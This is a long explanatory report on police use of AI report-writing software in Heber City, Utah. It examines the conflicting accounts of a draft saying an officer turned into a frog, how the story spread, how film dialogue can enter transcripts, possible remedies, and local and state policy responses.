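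On 25 November 2025, Sgt. Skyler Talbot told the Park Record that the office would not continue after the free trial. Having to look for the errors made deputies read and correct the drafts, but reduced the time they saved. Talbot considered the setting necessary if the office adopted the program, but he did not think buying Draft One with it on was "fiscally responsible" for an office with its size and number of calls. He still thought the technology was useful and said the decision could change within months or years.

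Talbot gave no timings, and six deputies are a small group. The police in Anchorage had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. By contrast, Holland told the Tribune that Provo officers had to remove inserted errors and contribute at least 10% of the text, yet those in the trial still reported large savings. Provo may have handled more calls or longer reports, or its officers may have overestimated the savings, as people often do with a tool they like. Neither department published measurements that would settle the matter.

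Heber City had the error-insertion setting turned off. Sever told the Park Record that he had not known about it and would have to look into its value, although he had told the city council about the frog report just before the trial began. Without the setting, the department could not directly test whether officers were reading their drafts. Draft One's bracketed prompts were a weak substitute because officers could delete them. The comparison with Summit County suggests that some of the time saved in Heber City may have come from less thorough checking.

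S.B. 180 does not require departments to publish their settings, so another Utah department could not easily have learned which ones Heber City used. Pitcher's next bill proposed requiring departments to publish them (Utah Legislature, 2026).

### A defence lawyer's objections and the chief's reply

David Ferguson, the head of Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, doubted that officers would review their drafts properly. He told the Park Record that he did not object to an officer cutting an hour's work to ten minutes, but he worried about the officer who then decided to do it in 30 seconds. He expected some departments to come to accept this. Because his concern is about the habits officers develop, a two-month trial in which they know their chief is watching the results is unlikely to show whether he is right.

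If officers stop checking, the work passes to defence lawyers, as Ferguson warned. Some of the hours police save would then be added to the workload of public defenders, whom the public also pays, and nobody in Heber City's trial counted those extra hours.

Like Stanley, Ferguson was concerned about officers' memories. He said people who compare notes tend to absorb each other's observations, and an officer who reads a draft may absorb details from it in the same way. The officer could then testify in good faith about something they never noticed. If the story is simply whatever the camera recorded, Ferguson asked, "why do we have officers testify at all?" But a detailed draft may also help an officer recall things accurately.

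Another concern was that transcription software may misunderstand accents and slang. Ferguson also expected software that uses video to misjudge people's faces, body language and behaviour, especially those of minorities. This objection applies more to Code Four, the program Heber City preferred, than to Draft One. Axon had found a similar problem in its own experiments with video. Ferguson added that defence lawyers would struggle to investigate how either program worked, since public-records laws do not apply to private companies as they do to the police.

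Sever replied that the supervisor and the records staff, who check every report after the officer signs it, would catch faulty ones. An officer who repeatedly failed to review AI drafts would face discipline and possibly dismissal. Sever also thought the public would benefit from having officers on the road, responding to calls and making drivers slow down, instead of at a desk.

Sever's reply only partly answers the worry about careless officers. Supervisors and records staff can spot a missing section or a sentence that makes no sense, but they usually were not at the scene. If a draft said the driver had consented to a search when only her passenger had, they would have to play the recording to notice. Sever did not say that they do this routinely. The threat of discipline also works only when somebody discovers the mistake. His reply does not address the officer's memory, since a supervisor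 cannot tell whether an officer remembers a detail or has just read it in the draft.

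## Two accounts of the frog report, and how the story spread, October 2025 to January 2026

In late October 2025, about a week before his officers began trying out report-writing software, Heber City police chief Parker Sever told his city council about a report from the police in West Jordan, where his son-in-law works. According to the Park Record, Sever read the report and thought "this really looks like an officer wrote it", until he came to a passage in which the officer "turned into a frog" and a wish-granting magic book appeared. He said that "they had, like, 'Harry Potter' on in the background" and that the software had added the television noise to the report.

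The second account comes from a FOX 13 News article of 19 December, later retitled *Ribbit ribbit! Artificial Intelligence programs used by Heber City police claim officer*. The station reported that the software had produced a police report "earlier this month" saying a Heber City officer had turned into a frog. Sgt. Rick Keel told the station that the software "picked up on the movie that was playing in the background", which he named as *The Princess and the Frog*. The words the station printed don't mention a magic book or wishes.

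| | Sever, in the Park Record | Keel, on FOX 13 News |
|---|---|---|
| Police department | West Jordan | Heber City, according to the station |
| Date | Before late October 2025 | December 2025, according to the station |
| Film | "Harry Potter" | *The Princess and the Frog* |
| What the software wrote | The officer turned into a frog, and a magic book granted wishes | An officer turned into a frog |
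| Software | Sever named none | Draft One, according to the station |
| How he knew | From his son-in-law; he also said he had read the report | He did not say |

Neither man claimed to have been at the scene. Sever is the better source for the wording, because he said he had read the text and could repeat some of it. But he was probably quoting from memory, and the Park Record does not make clear whether he said this to the council or to the paper's reporter some weeks later. The minutes or a recording of the October meeting might show how he first told the story.

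The station supplied the date and the department. Keel mentioned neither in the words it quoted. He said that this was when "we" learned to correct such reports, which most naturally means his own department. But his chief had been telling the story since October, so Keel might also have meant the police in general, or colleagues who had all heard it.

### One report or two

The simplest explanation for the conflicting accounts is that there was one report, from West Jordan, and FOX 13 News mistakenly attributed it to Heber City. Keel works for Sever and could easily have heard the chief's story. Both men described the same strange event and gave the same kind of cause for it.

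The station's dates also look unreliable. It reported that Heber City began testing both Draft One and Code Four in December, but at least one sergeant had been using Draft One since early November. If the station was wrong by a month about the start of the trial, it could also have misdated the frog report.

The Park Record's article also dates from December, since it reports which program the department preferred that month. It mentions only West Jordan's frog report. If Heber City's own officers had just produced a second one, Sever would have had good reason to mention it to a reporter covering his trial. He may have given the interview before the second report appeared, though, which weakens this point.

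The Park Record and FOX 13 News also used the same words, both writing that an officer "had shape-shifted into a frog". One reporter may have read the other's article, or both may have heard the phrase from the police. Either would make it more likely that they were writing about the same event.

Two details suggest that there were two reports. The station said plainly that the officer was from Heber City, and kept that statement when it changed the headline, and the two accounts involve different films. Two reports would not be so strange, since police often walk into homes where a children's film is on, and software that has mistaken a film for real events once could do it again. But it would be quite a coincidence if both reports said an officer had turned into a frog, within a few months, in two departments connected by the chief's family.

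It is much less likely that there was only one report and it came from Heber City. Sever spoke to the council before his department's trial began, so the Park Record would have to have misdated the meeting, or the department would have to have used such software earlier without anyone reporting it.

A single West Jordan report is more likely than two separate ones, but the evidence is circumstantial, and a copy of a Heber City draft would overturn this conclusion. West Jordan's police do not appear to have publicly mentioned a frog. The subject did not come up when KSL watched their demonstration of Draft One, or when The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) asked them about the program that February. The report may have come later in the year, or the department may not have wanted to bring it up.

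### Which film fits the sentence

The passage Sever quoted fits Keel's film better than his own. In *The Princess and the Frog*, a sorcerer turns a prince into a frog, and the heroine becomes one too when she kisses him. Characters wish on a star, and a mother reads the fairy tale of the frog prince aloud from a book, though the book does not grant the wishes.

In the Harry Potter films, turning a person into a frog is not an important part of the story and no book grants wishes, though there are enchanted books and chocolate frogs. Sever said "like", so he may have been unsure of the title and giving an example of the kind of film he meant.

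None of this proves that the Disney film was on. A draft made from a few overheard lines need not follow a film's plot, and many other children's films and cartoons have frogs, wishes and magic books. Keel, or whoever told him the story, may also have guessed the film from the frog in the report, since it is the best-known film about one.

### Could the frog have been an inserted error?

Alternatively, Draft One's error-insertion setting may have added the frog as a deliberate error, an explanation neither Sever nor Keel raised. The sample errors in Axon's guide include a criminal's hideout inside a painting, which opens with a secret word, and a convict who has to walk the plank in a community pool. Stanley mentions a flying squirrel that enters the scene. A magic book that grants wishes would be similar to these examples.

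The grammar of the passage is slight evidence for this. Draft One writes in the first person unless a department changes the setting, so an officer's draft would normally read "I turned into a frog". In Sever's version, "the officer" turned into one, and Axon's examples of inserted errors are also in the third person. But Sever may have been paraphrasing, West Jordan may have changed the setting, or the frog may have been a second officer at the scene.

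This explanation works only if the report came from West Jordan or another department that used the setting, because Heber City had it turned off. It is unknown whether West Jordan used it. Provo had used it by February 2025, so some Utah police had seen sentences of this kind. Sever did not know about the setting, so he would have had no reason to recognize an inserted error if his son-in-law had shown him one.

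There are still good reasons to doubt it. The program does not let an officer copy or submit a draft until the inserted errors are gone, so an officer in a department that used the setting would soon learn about it. Sever's son-in-law would have had to misunderstand what he saw or leave out the explanation when he told the story. Somebody also said a television was on. But if Keel was repeating Sever's story, his mention of a film does not independently confirm it, and the whole explanation goes back to one person in West Jordan whom no reporter has quoted.

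The film is still the more likely cause, because it is the only one given by anyone who says he read the report, but it is less certain than most of the coverage implied.

A saved copy of the draft could have shown whether the frog came from the model or was added later by the program or a person. Axon's newer option for keeping drafts stores the model's text before the program inserts any errors, but it came too late for the report that Sever described.

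### Which program wrote it

Most outlets that name a program name Draft One, and they probably got the name from FOX 13 News. The station wrote that "Draft One was the software used to create the Disney-inspired police report," without attributing this to Keel or anyone else. It updated the article after publication, so the sentence may be a later addition. Tangermann's *Cops Forced to Explain Why AI Generated Police Report Claimed Officer Transformed*, published by the technology site Futurism, credits the station and also names Draft One. Techdirt named Draft One too, while Axios referred only to an AI program.

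Sever's account also suggests that the software was Draft One. He did not name it, but West Jordan had tried Draft One and was still using it in February 2025. The department could have changed to another program by the autumn, and the Park Record described its software as "recently implemented", which only loosely fits a program in use since the winter. Even so, Draft One is the best guess whether the frog report came from West Jordan or Heber City.

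If Draft One did write the report, Keel may not have been the officer who used it. Heber City gave the two programs to different officers, and Keel used Code Four when he demonstrated the technology for the station. As a sergeant helping to run the trial, he could have tried both. But if he had only Code Four, he must have heard about the frog from somebody else, even if the report came from his own department.

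### Was it a real case, and did anyone sign it?

It is also unknown whether the recording came from a real call. Officers trying out new software often record staged scenes, as a West Jordan sergeant did when he played a member of the public for KSL. A film could have been on during a test like that, and the frog report would then not have been part of a criminal case. Sever said that "they" had the film on, which sounds more like people in a home that an officer was visiting, but one pronoun is weak evidence.

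Keel's remark about correcting reports suggests that an officer noticed the frog before the report went any further. The article *Utah PD testing AI report writing software shares comical error* on Police1, a news site for police officers, said the department had to make "a slight edit to one of its reports". It credits FOX 13 News, so it does not confirm that the edit took place.

Sever's claim to have read the text makes this harder to judge. Draft One did not keep the model's original text at the time, so Sever could have read an unsigned draft from another city's police only if somebody showed him the screen or kept a picture or a copy. If he read a finished report, an officer had signed it with the frog still in it, which would be a much more serious failure. The Park Record used his story to explain why officers review their drafts, which fits an unsigned draft better, but it did not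 report how he saw the text.

The two departments may still have records that would answer some of these questions, because Draft One's log lists the recordings behind each draft. Heber City's trial was small, so someone could probably play all the recordings on its list and listen for a film. The search would take much longer in West Jordan, where officers had used the program for most of a year, unless the officer came forward. A recording that picked up the film would show the date, the place and the title.

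### How the story spread

FOX 13 News' article mentioned the frog in its opening paragraph from the day it was published, but the first headline was about how AI was helping to keep the streets safer. The headline about the frog came on 1 January, and within a week the story was in the national press.

Tim Cushing, who wrote Techdirt's article, guessed that the station first chose a mild headline to stay on good terms with the police, then realized that the frog would attract more readers. The part about readers is plausible, but he had no evidence for the part about the police, and a station that wanted to protect them would hardly have opened with the frog.

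Techdirt had a stronger case in objecting to the original headline. Keel had said that the software saved him time, but the station did not report how he or his colleagues used that time, so the article gave readers no reason to believe that anybody was safer.

Axios' article of 7 January contained no new reporting on the frog. It used the story as a light introduction to the risk that AI would carry errors and bias into criminal justice, then moved on to drones, licence-plate readers and a plan in Austin, Texas, since paused by the city, for park cameras that would analyse people's behaviour. Many readers must have met the story as an established fact about Heber City, with no sign that the chief had told it differently.

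Other outlets made the event sound more official than it was. FOX 13 News had reported a sergeant telling an amusing story while he showed a television crew some software he liked. Tangermann wrote that the department "was forced to explain" the report, and NDTV used the same phrase and said in its headline that the department had issued a "clarification". Gwilliam (2026) wrote in *Cop's AI-generated police report claims officer "turned into a frog"* that the police "later discovered" the cause, though Keel had not described any investigation.

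Law Officer's *Did A Police Officer Turn Into A Frog?* (2026), an article on a police news site dated 6 January, quoted "shape-shifted into a frog" as a line from the police report, but the words were the station's own. The nearest thing to a real quotation is the passage that Sever recited, which has "turned into". Law Officer also wrote that this had happened "during a routine incident", although neither Keel nor Sever had described the incident.

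### The staged traffic stop

The most misleading error is the claim that the frog report came from the demonstration FOX 13 News filmed. In that demonstration, Keel pulled over a driver who knew it was an exercise, introduced himself as "Rick with the Heber PD" and explained why he had stopped the car. Code Four then generated a report from his body-camera recording. That report needed corrections, but it did not say that anyone had turned into a frog.

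MotorBiscuit, a website about cars, combined the demonstration with the story Keel had told. In its version, the police fed footage of the staged stop into an AI system, and the first draft said Keel himself had turned into a frog. This contradicts the station's article, which placed the frog report earlier in the month and attributed it to Draft One, while the demonstration used Code Four.

MotorBiscuit also said the driver's pretend offence was watching Netflix at the wheel. This detail may come from the station's video, since its written article breaks off just before Keel gives the reason for the stop. It may also explain the mix-up, because a writer who saw both a stop for watching Netflix and a film in the background could easily have assumed that the driver had been watching *The Princess and the Frog*.

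The same article rearranged Keel's quotations. He had told the station he was not "the most tech-savvy person" to make the point that the software was easy to use. MotorBiscuit placed the remark between his explanation of the frog and his comment about correcting reports, where it reads like an excuse for the mistake.

Whether the frog appeared in the demonstration matters to anyone using the story as evidence about the software, because a reporter would then have seen it, and the program, recording and date would all be known. In the demonstration the station saw, Code Four wrote a fairly ordinary report that needed corrections. When Sgt. Josh Weishar demonstrated Draft One, the Park Record described a draft full of prompts and mentioned no frog. Techdirt suggested that the police had "probably" used only Code Four on the day of the station's visit because Draft One had produced the frog.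 They may equally have chosen Code Four because it was cheaper and they were leaning towards buying it.

Rude Vulture's *AI Used for Police Reports Hallucinates Officer's "Transformation" Into a Frog* combines the two accounts differently. It evidently draws on Sever's account, because it has him appearing before city officials in late October. But it calls him "Officer Parker Sever", identifies him as the officer who turned into a frog, and calls the program "Code 4". It also omits West Jordan, and so leaves out the main reason for doubting that the report came from Heber City.

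### How two incident databases recorded it

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that collects news of harm and danger from AI. Its entry, *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah*, places the event in Heber City and names Draft One. The page labels the summary and the reasons for the classification as AI-generated and warns readers not to report them as the OECD's official views.

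According to the entry, the frog was "included in an official police report", but nobody has established this, and the text may never have got beyond a draft. The entry also describes the error in two incompatible ways. Its summary attributes the error to misunderstood background sound from a Disney film, but its reasons for the classification refer to a program "hallucinating content unrelated to reality".

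The unproven statement affects how the monitor classifies the event. The OECD separates incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. The entry classifies the frog report as an incident and lists harm to reputation, to the public interest and to human or fundamental rights. But its stated reasons, that such an error "can harm" police records and could "potentially affect" people's rights, describe a hazard. If an officer deleted the sentence before signing, it affected nobody's rights, and the only damage was some embarrassment for the police and for Axon.

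The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection of news about AI failures, holds a copy of the Park Record's article as its report number 6772. Because the database stores the article's full text, readers can see that Sever attributed the frog report to West Jordan and told the story before Heber City's trial began. The OECD's entry places the case in Heber City, so anyone who combined the two lists without reading the articles could count two incidents where there was probably one.

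## How dialogue from a film can end up in a police report

Because neither the recording nor the draft behind the frog story is public, any account of what went wrong inside the software is a reconstruction. This one assumes that a film really was playing near the camera and that the software was Draft One. Axon has described the general steps itself. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*, a short paper written mostly by Axon employees, explain how the system turns a faulty transcript into a draft. (ASR stands for automatic speech recognition.)

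### From the television to the transcript

A body camera's microphone picks up a television just as it picks up a person. Many transcription systems begin by finding the parts of a recording that contain speech, but this step does not remove film dialogue, because an actor's voice is human speech. *Integrating Voice-Based Machine Learning Technology into Complex Home Environments* (2022) describes a speech detector that worked well in real homes. It rejected footsteps and music without lyrics, but correctly let television sound through whenever an actor or newsreader was talking.

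Speech recognition then transcribes the words. It may transcribe the film more accurately than the resident, because actors speak clearly and a television is often louder than a person across the room. Television is also a common sound in homes. In *Automated detection of foreground speech with wearable sensing in everyday home environments* (2022), smartwatches recorded people in 18 homes, and television made up 22% of the data, slightly more than the wearer's own speech. The participants followed a script of activities, so television's share may be different on an ordinary evening.

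A film can disrupt speaker labelling even when the software transcribes none of its dialogue. *The Multimodal Information based Speech Processing (MISP) 2022 Challenge* (2023), a report on a contest that used recordings from homes, describes a case in which actors on television drowned out the person speaking. In another case, television noise led the software to attribute one person's words to someone else.

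Axon's engineers knew of these problems. Kulkarni and colleagues write that background voices and radio chatter distort the transcripts, and that the software may assign part of one person's speech to another when several people talk at once. They add that language models can have trouble filtering this out.

### From the transcript to the narrative

The language model receives only text. A person listening to the recording would recognize a film from the music, the acting and the sound of a television speaker, but none of that is in the transcript. In the system that Kulkarni and colleagues describe, the model also doesn't use the incident type or charge that the officer entered. Axon left these out so that the draft would reflect the transcript and not draw conclusions about the suspect. This is a sensible protection, but it also removes a clue to which lines are irrelevant.

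Suppose an officer visits a home about a stolen bicycle while a children's film is playing, and the software mistakes the film's voices for the resident's.

| Line | Words in the transcript | Faulty label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "When did you last see the bike?" | Officer | Officer |
| 2 | "About ten last night, on the porch." | Resident | Resident |
| 3 | "Okay. My partner's checking the yard now." | Officer | Officer |
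| 4 | "Oh no! He's turned into a frog!" | Resident | Television |
| 5 | "Quick, open the magic book and make a wish!" | Resident | Television |
| 6 | "Was the bike locked?" | Officer | Officer |
| 7 | "Yes, to the railing." | Resident | Resident |

With the faulty labels, the model could connect "he" in line 4 to the partner, the last person mentioned, and write, "My partner checked the yard, where he turned into a frog."

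That sentence requires two mistakes. The wrong label alone would give "The resident said that my partner had turned into a frog", which is false but still attributes the claim to a person. The model also has to drop "the resident said" and report the words as an event, as in the passage Sever recited.

Language models do this fairly often. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, call it "viewpoint distortion" and found it in 20.8% of 192 summaries written by the model Llama 3.3. The summaries were of typed conversations between a person and an AI assistant, so the input showed exactly what was written and by whom. The rate may be quite different for a newer model with Axon's instructions, but the mistake can happen even with an accurate transcript.

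If lines 4 and 5 were labelled "television", the model could leave them out or mention that a television was on. But ordinary speaker labelling, even if it worked perfectly, would only mark them as "Speaker 3", which the model could reasonably treat as another person in the house.

### Why it doesn't help to tell the model to keep to the recording

Axon promises in its product literature that "every draft reflects only the evidence and the officer's narration". In the invented example, the evidence is a recording that mentions the frog, so a model could exactly follow an instruction to use only the recording and still put the frog in the report.

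The instruction might even make the problem worse. Nothing in the transcript shows that the line comes from a story, so to leave the frog out, the model has to infer this from its general knowledge that people do not turn into frogs. A model strictly told to add nothing of its own may be less likely to make that inference, though this is a guess, since Axon's full instructions are not public.

Axon could instead tell the model to flag anything that sounds like a broadcast. That would probably catch dialogue about a frog or a magic book, but many lines in films are things people also say in real life.

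### A film line that looks true

Suppose line 4 had been "If he comes back here, I'll kill him." With the same faulty label, the draft could read, "The resident said that if the thief came back, she would kill him." Victims of theft say such things, and the sentence fits the rest of the report, so the officer and any supervisor would have little reason to question it.

A line about a gun in the bedroom could do more harm. The next officers sent to the house might arrive expecting an armed resident, and a prosecutor might read the line as an admission if the resident was not allowed to own a gun. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026), a study of AI and police video, lists another speaker's threats among the worst things software could wrongly attribute to a suspect.

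The frog story became known because it was absurd. A believable line from a crime drama may go unnoticed, so the story doesn't show how often film dialogue gets into reports.

### When speech recognition invents the words

A film's soundtrack can also cause errors when nobody is talking, because some speech recognition software writes fluent sentences over music, noise or silence. The best-known study of this, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), ran 13,140 short interview clips through OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper, in April and May 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. Whisper invented phrases or whole sentences in 1.4% of the transcripts, and 38% of those contained something harmful, such as violence or a made-up name. The inventions changed from one run to the next, even though the researchers had left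 the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, at zero.

By December 2023, Whisper invented text for only 12 of the 187 clips on which it had done so that spring. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable inventions when they ran those clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI. But they had chosen the clips because Whisper failed on them, so the other services may have failed on different clips.

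Newer studies use clips that contain no speech, so any text in the transcript is invented. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper large-v3, a later version, which produced text for 40.3% of the clips, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9% for the same version on different clips, so the rate depends heavily on the choice of sounds. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three other recognizers, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and Funasr-ASR, produced text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise.

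It is unclear how far this applies to Draft One. Kulkarni and colleagues say the system can work with several speech recognition models, but do not name them. Axon's May 2026 guide shows that officers' dictation goes through Microsoft's speech service, so the recordings may go through it too.

The speech recognizer is unlikely to have made up the frog from nothing. Made-up text is usually a stock phrase such as "Thank you for watching", and a frog, a magic book and wishes sound much more like parts of one real story. But a recognizer could have built on a few overheard words. In one clip in *Careless Whisper*, a speaker mentioned only bread and peanut butter, and Whisper added a recipe that nobody had read out.

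### Tests on body-camera sound

The standard measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number actually spoken. It does not measure whether a speaker was in the room, so a recognizer that gets every word of a film right will score well if the correct transcript includes the television. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the measure also hides invented text, because a dangerous false sentence may add no more to the score than a few harmless slips.

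Researchers usually measure the error rate of speaker-labelling software as the share of time it gets wrong by missing speech, detecting speech where there is none or confusing two speakers. *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems on 196.6 hours of phone calls, meetings and online video. The best had an error rate of 11.2%. Missed speech was the main problem, followed by confusion between speakers.

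Body-camera recordings are harder for software to process, but the tests are small. In *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence*, Vishnoi, Khurana and colleagues (2026) built a system for them and measured a labelling error of 44.7%, a word error rate of 32.4% and about one word in ten assigned to the wrong speaker. They used only eight recordings, half of them from other sources such as television studios and the British parliament, and the word error rate covers 484 words, a few minutes of talk. Removing noise helped the software tell speakers apart but made the transcription worse, so filtering the sound first is not an easy fix.

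Senthil and Fokoué (2026), in *Enhancing Law-Enforcement Audio Transcription*, tested a small version of Whisper, which got 62% of the words wrong on body-camera audio. Extra training on such recordings cut this to 37%, but its error rate was still 79% on crash scenes, compared with 38% on simple traffic stops. The test set had only six recordings, and a commercial product would probably use a much stronger model.

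An earlier project in Rochester, New York, had a larger collection of 1,225 police videos. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (Srbinovska, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software captured the officer's voice well but had more trouble separating civilians. In recordings longer than half an hour, it often began to confuse or swap the speakers. The paper gives no error rate for this, but it is worrying because a defendant's words matter at least as much as the officer's.

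The police radio adds voices from people who are not at the scene. Srivastava, Chou and colleagues (2024) collected 46 hours of radio traffic for *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* and found that both people and software had difficulty transcribing it.

In the most informative test, from November 2026, Mustafa and Husain gave recent AI models both the sound and the video of 27 British body-camera recordings, 118 minutes in total. They asked the models to transcribe the speech, identify each speaker as an officer, a member of the public or someone else, and list events such as a search or a handcuffing.

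| System | Word error rate | Utterances with the wrong speaker | Reported events that the recording did not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's own system | 5.7% | 27.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.9% | 30.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 12.5% | 36.2% | 21.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 13.7% | 47.6% | 29.5% |

The two best systems transcribed more than 90% of the words correctly but got the speaker wrong more than a quarter of the time, although the speaker errors include utterances that a system missed altogether. The results still suggest that by 2026 the main weakness was identifying who had spoken, which is also what goes wrong when a film is playing.

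News outlets had published 24 of the 27 recordings, often because the incident was serious, so the recordings are not typical of police work. Some of the models' training data may also have included the footage or coverage of it. Mustafa and Husain did not test Draft One or Code Four, and they report no separate results for televisions.

### What the remedies would catch

The most direct remedy is software that recognizes sound from a loudspeaker. It could catch the threat as well as the frog, because it relies on sound rather than meaning. In *Discriminate natural versus loudspeaker emitted speech* (Le, Gilberton and Duong, 2019), a model distinguished live voices from played-back ones with up to about 90% accuracy in controlled recordings. Newer models may do better, but 90% would not be enough to delete lines automatically. If 20 of 200 recorded utterances came from a television, a model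 with 90% accuracy would catch about 18 of them and wrongly flag about 18 of the 180 live ones. Some loudspeaker speech is also evidence, such as a threatening voicemail that a victim plays to the officer. It would be safer to mark the flagged lines in the transcript and let the officer decide.

Video can also help, because a system like Code Four's might detect that a television is on or that nobody's lips are moving. Kim, Anjum and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Attention System (SAS)*, tested a related task, deciding whether somebody in a room is talking to a voice-controlled device. Their system caught 83% of the speech meant for the device with sound alone and 93% with a camera added, and the camera also reduced false detections. This was a company's test on its own private data. The task is harder with a body camera, which points wherever the officer's chest does, so the television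 may be behind the officer or in the next room. Video also creates a new risk, because the software might describe a fight on the screen as a fight in the house.

If every sentence in a draft has a timestamp that links to the recording, an officer who clicks on the threat will hear the film's music. But few officers would click on a sentence that looks normal. Mustafa and Husain warn that a link to the footage can make a wrong statement look as if somebody has already checked it. The timestamps may also be inaccurate. For events that their best system identified correctly, the overlap between its time interval and the human annotators' averaged only 44% of the total time the two intervals covered.

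A second AI model could check the draft before the officer sees it. If it compares the draft only with the transcript, it will catch inventions but miss the threat, which is in the transcript. An officer making the same comparison would miss it too. The model might flag the frog as impossible. Such checkers also make mistakes, and Ramnath and colleagues found the models they tested only moderately good at spotting errors in summaries.

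A checker that can watch and hear the recording has a better chance of catching this mistake. Mustafa and Husain used one to judge whether the recording supported each of 100 events, and it agreed with human reviewers on 96. It wrongly accepted one of the 25 events that the reviewers had rejected, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as one in five. They also point out that a supported event is "faithful to the record, not necessarily to what happened". Unless the checker is instructed to look for broadcasts, it may accept a gunshot in a film because it is clearly audible.

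Using a second model to repair the speaker labels is riskier. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that a language model summarizing a meeting can make up for some errors in the words and labels. But *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) says that a model not trained for such repairs can add more errors than it removes. In the bicycle example, the second model probably wouldn't change the label on the threat, because the threat sounds natural coming from the resident.

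Newer speech recognition should reduce invented text. Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper large-v3's internal signals and cut the rate at which it produced text for clips without speech from 86.9% to 27.3%. The system in *Whisper-Aware LLM* produced text for only 4.5% of noise-only files. Neither change would keep film dialogue out of a report, because the dialogue is real speech, which a better recognizer will transcribe more accurately. A newer language model is more likely to recognize a famous scene or reject the claim that an officer turned into a frog. It will still have trouble with an ordinary threat from a film if it receives only a mislabeled transcript.

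The simplest remedy is for the officer to ask for the television to be turned off or, if there is no time for that, to say aloud that a film is on, so that the transcript includes a warning. Axon's 2026 guide also describes a step before drafting in which officers can type or dictate extra details, and they could mention the film there. No published test shows how reliably the model would then leave the film out, and an officer who never noticed the television would not mention it.

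## What Heber City and lawmakers did next, January to May 2026

Heber City's police kept using AI to write reports after their free trials, which were due to end in January 2026. On 20 February, the local radio station KPCW mentioned in *Heber City employs AI to design patriotic monument* (2026) that the department was relying on AI to review body-camera footage and write incident reports. In May, according to KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing*, Chief Parker Sever said that a report that might once have taken an officer an hour could now take about ten minutes. He also thought the AI's report was "better than what the officers were writing previously", partly because urgent calls often interrupt officers while they write.

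Sever gave no measurements, and ten minutes isn't long enough to replay a half-hour recording. He judged the quality by reading some of the reports, which can show whether they are clear but not whether they are accurate. The West Jordan report had also looked to him like an officer's work until he read the part about the frog.

Neither article names the program, its price or the safeguards the department has turned on, and no purchase contract appears to be public. The department was leaning towards Code Four in December but may not have bought it. If it chose Draft One instead, it is unclear whether it has turned on the error-insertion setting, which was off during the trial. Both articles rely on city officials, and KPCW notes that Heber City helps fund the station.

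The department has also started using live translation. When an officer double-taps the body camera, it translates a Spanish speaker's words into English and the officer's into Spanish, speaking both aloud. Sever said it could detect 70 to 90 languages, though investigations and interviews still need professional translators. The camera's microphone could pick up the synthetic voice, giving report-writing software another voice to confuse with those of people at the scene. A mistranslation could then end up in the report as something a person said.

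### The city's own AI policy

Heber City's council first discussed an AI policy for city staff on 6 January, five days after FOX 13 News put the frog in its headline. The draft minutes published by Heber City (2026) list Sever among the staff present but do not mention the frog or AI-written police reports, although somebody may have raised either subject, since minutes are only a summary. The policy was the last item for a vote at a meeting that ran until 10:30 p.m., and the council postponed its decision to 20 January. The policy is not on the published agenda for the 20 January meeting.

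The papers for 20 January include Sever's written assessment of his department, in which he does not mention report-writing software. He listed a splash pad on the police station's front lawn among the department's opportunities and added, "Just making sure you are reading this". Draft One has a setting that similarly inserts deliberate errors into a draft report to check that the officer reads it.

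The council unanimously approved the policy on 21 April. KPCW's *Heber City sets guardrails on AI use with new policy* (2026) reports that staff must say how they used AI in anything they share with the council or the public. They may not use free or public AI tools for city work, or let AI decide whom to hire or fire. Department heads and supervisors must attend training every quarter, whereas the January draft made training optional.

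It is unclear whether the policy covers the police. It probably does, unless the Employee Handbook makes an exception, because city staff planned to put the policy in the handbook and police officers are city employees. But a resident who criticized a different draft policy at the January meeting said the police had broad discretion under separate rules, so the city may treat them separately here too.

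The policy may add little even if it covers officers, because S.B. 180, Utah's 2025 disclosure law, already requires their reports to include a notice of AI use. A requirement to keep the software's first draft would have added more. In January, council members asked staff to address how long the city must keep AI-generated records. KPCW says the training will cover records retention but does not say whether a police draft counts as a record.

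### What S.B. 205 would have required

While the city worked on its policy, State Senator Stephanie Pitcher tried to make police departments publish the settings they used. Her bill, S.B. 205, went through three versions. The last version, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), would have added several duties to S.B. 180 from 6 May 2026.

It first defined an "oversight or safeguard setting" as one that deals with transparency, safeguards on content, or human checking of what generative AI produces. The definition gave four examples:

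- a minimum amount of human editing before an officer can complete a report
- a notice that AI drafted the report
- the insertion of obvious errors into a draft
- limits on the types of crime for which officers may use the software

All four are options that departments control in Draft One, so the drafters probably had Axon's product in mind. The list was not exhaustive, and Draft One's newer option to save the model's original text could arguably have counted too, because it makes the software's part in a report easier to see.

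Each department would have had to list in its policy the settings available in each program its officers could use, and state whether it required each setting, did not use it, or let employees turn it off or bypass it. A department that used none of them could have complied by saying so. Even that might have been useful in Heber City, where Sever had not known that the error-insertion setting existed, because somebody would have had to go through the settings to write the list.

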